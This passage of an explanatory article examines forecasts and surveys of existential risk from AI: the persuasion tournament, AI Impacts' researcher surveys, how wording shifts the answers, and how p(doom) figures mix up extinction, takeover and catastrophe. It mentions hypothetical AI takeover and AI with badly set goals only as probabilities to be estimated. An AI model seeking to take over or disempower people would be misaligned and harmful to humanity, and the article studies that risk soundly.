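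The format may be partly to blame. Participants had to spread their attention over dozens of questions, and some complained that others made little effort. A few answers made no sense, such as a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050.

Nobody could check the forecasts for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about other views, but it can't correct a mistake that most forecasters share.

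The experts' estimates may also reflect who took part and what they read. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. Wording can also greatly affect the answers of people who haven't thought about such questions. Members of the public gave a median estimate for extinction of 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another that used odds and different example probabilities.

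Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks.

### How the forecasters have done since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall.

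Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, especially the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' median estimate for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably cost about $60 million to train.

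These misses are evidence against the view that AI would turn out to be mostly hype, so the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate now looks too low to the extent that they relied on that view. The argument about remote survivors is unaffected because it doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves at mathematics.

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. It also finds that combining forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending past trends, which can't be done for human extinction because there is no past trend to extend.

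The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys experts about AI's progress and effects on society. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the panel's median expert expects AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century". An expert could expect an effect this large without expecting a superintelligence.

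### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues took part, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

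AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the surveys have used four wordings of the extinction question. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, so the difference must come from the wording or from who happened to get the question.

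AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the recipients responded, and the analysis included 1,580 people. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median estimate had doubled to 10%.

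The doubling probably overstates how much opinion changed. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 2% of respondents had switched to an answer below 10%, the combined median would have been below 10% too.

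The spread of answers is more informative than the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He takes this as evidence that the field can't agree on anything.

Nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered. Either people who worry about AI or enthusiasts may be more likely to fill in such a survey. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less. A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question before the event began.

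Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The worry is fair, since most respondents have rarely considered the question. Only 3% named existential risk in a survey that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their own main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier.

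The 2024 answers about timing show how much wording can matter to experts too. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later.

About 70% of the researchers surveyed expressed substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

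### One number for different events

People's p(doom) figures refer to different disasters, and some lack a date or depend on conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some examples. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall figure could be much lower if he expected governments to act.

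Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which could include disasters that most people survive as well as extinction.

The difference between extinction and takeover alone can change a number several-fold. Suppose someone thinks that an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening, and that if it happens, it has a 25% chance of causing extinction. The second figure is about what Greenblatt guessed. If extinction without a takeover is too unlikely to matter, then

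P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

or 5%. Asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, this person would answer 20%, assuming a takeover would last. They would answer 5% if asked about extinction alone and 25% if asked to assume a takeover. A newspaper could print all three as their p(doom).

The chance of extinction alone can't be calculated from a survey answer like this. Another person might also put takeover at 20% but think it would lead to extinction only 5% of the time, which makes their chance of extinction 1%. They would still give AI Impacts the same answer. If the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey are consistent, their median for extinction alone can be no higher than 10%, and it could be far lower.

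None of these surveys asks people to assume that a hostile superintelligence exists. Their estimates therefore account for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, or that it turns out to be harmless, and will usually be much lower than the chance that a hostile one would kill everyone.

Survey results can sound alarming even when they concern catastrophes far smaller than extinction. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They thought each of 18 risks had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,200 worldwide, or more than $100 billion in losses.

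Polls of the public often don't ask for a probability. In a September 2026 poll of about 2,100 American adults, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the poll. Of the whole sample, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. A "moderate" risk could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

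### What an estimate of extinction can mean

These surveys are good evidence that informed opinion is divided, with no consensus that the risk is either high or negligible. Serious concern extends well beyond a few campaigners and company founders, but many researchers think the risk is 1% or less.

More answers don't necessarily add evidence, because people read the same arguments and each other's estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their 10% estimate matches the median of the latest survey of researchers, but Kauk warns that the models' answers aren't independent judgements and probably reflect published polls. Researchers who have seen those polls aren't fully independent either.

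Survey estimates of extinction risk are also opinions that can't be checked against a frequency, because there are no past cases of human extinction to count. When a weather forecaster says there is a 10% chance of rain, by contrast, people can look at all the days with that forecast and check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has put the chance of disaster at 10–20%, said that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

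We wouldn't learn much about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were right by waiting until 2100, either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction by AI before then, and the AI experts gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03.
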